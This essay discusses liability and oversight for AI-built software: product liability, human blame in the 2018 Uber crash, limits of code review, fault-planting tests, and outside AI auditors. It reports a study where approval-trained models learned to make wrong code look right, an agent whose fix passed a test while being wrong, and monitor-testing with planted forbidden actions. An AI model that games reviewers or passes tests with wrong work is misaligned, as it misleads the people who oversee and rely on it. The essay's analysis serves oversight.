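People often have to answer for things they don't understand. Restaurant owners are responsible for food poisoning even if they know no microbiology. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, extend the same principle to software, including AI. If a connected kettle overheats and burns down a kitchen, the kettle's owner can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect existed, as long as the owner shows that it was likely.

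So accountability doesn't depend on people being able to read the product's code. The manufacturer has to pay even if nobody finds the faulty instruction, which gives it a good reason to test its kettles thoroughly. But liability works mainly through money and after the harm is done. It is less effective when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when the harm is hard to put a price on.

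Who gets blamed also matters. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A crash in Arizona in March 2018 fits the description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber,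 but the employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

The employee was at fault, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that nearly always worked for hours at a time, which people are known to do badly. A software company does something similar if it tells a programmer to approve forty agent-written changes a day. Putting the programmer's name on each change shows whom to blame but doesn't make the changes safer. Approval is a real check only if the programmer has enough time to examine the changes, access to the relevant records, and the authority to refuse without being punished for the delay.

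### How well people review AI-written code

Even with the time and authority to check, people miss many errors. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The researchers then trained the model on human approval, a standard method at the time. After the training, its programs were correct no more often, but people accepted wrong ones about 18 percentage points more often because the model had become better at producing programs that looked right.

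The people who write AI-assisted code can misjudge it too. In a 2023 study by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford, programmers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who worked without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure.

Today's models write much better code than the ones in these experiments, so there are fewer mistakes to miss. But people also find mistakes harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Reading code is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved ninety-nine good changes probably won't read the hundredth with full attention.

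The volume of code is also a problem. A 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco recommended reading no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 134 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read the 67,000 lines of Cloudflare's Next.js replacement, which took one week to build. Most companies that use agents heavily will therefore have to choose which code people read.

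Reviewers who know a system well still catch mistakes that tests miss. *Build to Last* (Howard, 2025) recounts an example from the compiler designer Chris Lattner. A senior engineer let an agent fix a bug, and the agent's change removed the symptom but was completely wrong. It would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand. The engineer was experienced enough not to accept it merely because a test passed. Lattner worries about teams that stop trying to understand their code, because they need that understanding to judge the next change. This is one expert's opinion, from before the much better agents of 2026, but it suggests that people should spend their limited reading time on how the parts fit together rather than on individual lines.

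AI can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI researchers found in 2024 that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

A company can test its reviewers, whether they are people or models, by planting faults for them to find. Airports test baggage screeners this way by occasionally inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. A software team could plant 20 harmless faults among the week's changes. If the reviewers find 12 of them and 30 real faults, they are catching about 60%, so the changes probably contained around 30 × 20/12 = 50 real faults, of which 20 remain. This estimate is too optimistic if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones, as they often are, but it still gives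 the team a better idea of how many faults were missed than a list of approvals does.

### Outside auditors

AI companies are about to get a layer that exists only for oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

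Auditors give people outside an AI company more to rely on than the company's word. AI models don't need auditors to work, and audits may well slow their release. An audit report is also an abstraction layer. It replaces thousands of logs, tests and interviews with a short opinion that a minister or a customer can use, and like any such layer, it can leave out something important.

Financial auditing is a cautionary example because companies there also hire the firms that check them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. In response, the United States restricted such consulting and created a public board to inspect auditors.

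AI auditors will also face the problem that nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims. They can still check whether a company logs what its agents do, plant a forbidden action to see whether its monitors raise an alarm, and find out whether the person who receives the alarm is allowed to shut the system down.
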